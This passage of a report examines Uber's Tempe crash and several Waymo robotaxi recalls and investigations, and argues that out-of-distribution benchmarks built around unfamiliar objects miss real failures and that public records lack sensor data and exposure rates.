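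The crash also shows that error labels can become outdated within months. Uber reran the scene in simulation with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. Uber reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time to avoid her. The scene would no longer count as an error for that version, although it would still be a good test.

A benchmark could stage this scene with a dummy and a bicycle, at night and away from a crosswalk. Besides OOD scores, it could record the time until the first correct classification and how many times the classification changed before then.

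### What robotaxi recalls involve

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes the reports that manufacturers file when they recall a product. For automated vehicles, a recall can mean a software update. The recalls discussed here all involve Waymo's robotaxis, so they may not be typical of other companies.

In the first case, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The vehicles had evidently responded to the bus, which suggests a planning fault, although they may also have lost track of its signals.

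*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and that violations continued afterwards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the new software. Old failures are therefore worth keeping as test scenes even after a company says it has fixed them.

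NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the incident that led to the second recall, in which an empty Waymo vehicle met an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. According to the report, the software could let a vehicle slow down and then drive into the water, and 3,791 vehicles were affected. The slowing suggests that the system had detected something. It may have misjudged the water, or the planner may have accepted the risk.

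Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo responded by updating its maps with more weather-related limits. These limits narrow the conditions in which the vehicles operate, but don't necessarily help them recognise water.

A third problem, reported by Waymo in June 2026, was that its vehicles could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. The fault affected 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). Motor1 counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

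Two more recalls followed in November, concerning closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). According to the California regulator, three vehicles entered construction zones and a fourth tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

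NHTSA also investigates single crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. According to Motor1, Waymo said its vehicle detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. If so, the child was a familiar object that came into view too late for the vehicle to stop.

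| Case | Most likely type | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Familiar object, planning fault | Clips in which the bus keeps signalling after the vehicle has stopped |
| Flooded road | Unusual road surface, possibly a planning fault | Wet roads and standing water of different depths |
| Closed freeway lanes | Familiar objects in an unusual layout | The same cones and barriers beside an open lane and across a closed one |
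| Manual traffic control | Familiar people in an unusual role | An officer whose signals contradict the traffic lights |
| Child in Santa Monica | Familiar object hidden from view | Delay from the first frame in which the child is visible |

None of these cases was caused by a strange object like those in STU or AnoVox. A monitor that scores objects individually could accept every cone across a closed lane, because the cones are ordinary and only their arrangement matters. Benchmarks made up mainly of unfamiliar objects therefore omit several failures that have occurred on real roads.

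But recalls are a biased sample of failures. A software recall usually addresses a fault that can recur across a fleet, whereas a vehicle may meet a fallen surfboard only once. Novel objects could cause many one-off failures without leading to a recall.

### What the public records omit

The largest gap in these records is the missing sensor data. Recall reports describe events in a few sentences, without the images, point clouds or model outputs needed to run a monitor. The NTSB's table for Tempe is unusually detailed, but it lists classifications without confidence scores. Without the training data, outsiders also can't tell whether a flooded road or a closed lane was OOD for the model.

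The failure records also don't include how often vehicles encountered the situation in which they failed. Thirteen incidents in construction zones would be a failure rate of 1% if Waymo's vehicles had encountered 1,300 such zones, and 0.01% if they had encountered 130,000. The number of recalled vehicles doesn't provide this information, because it only counts vehicles with the faulty software.

Failure records also contain few cases in which nothing went wrong, so they could show how many failures a monitor would have caught but not how many false alarms it would have raised. A monitor that flagged every cone, for example, would catch all 13 incidents. To expose such a monitor, a company would have to release a random sample of ordinary drives along with the failures, preferably from the same roads and software version.
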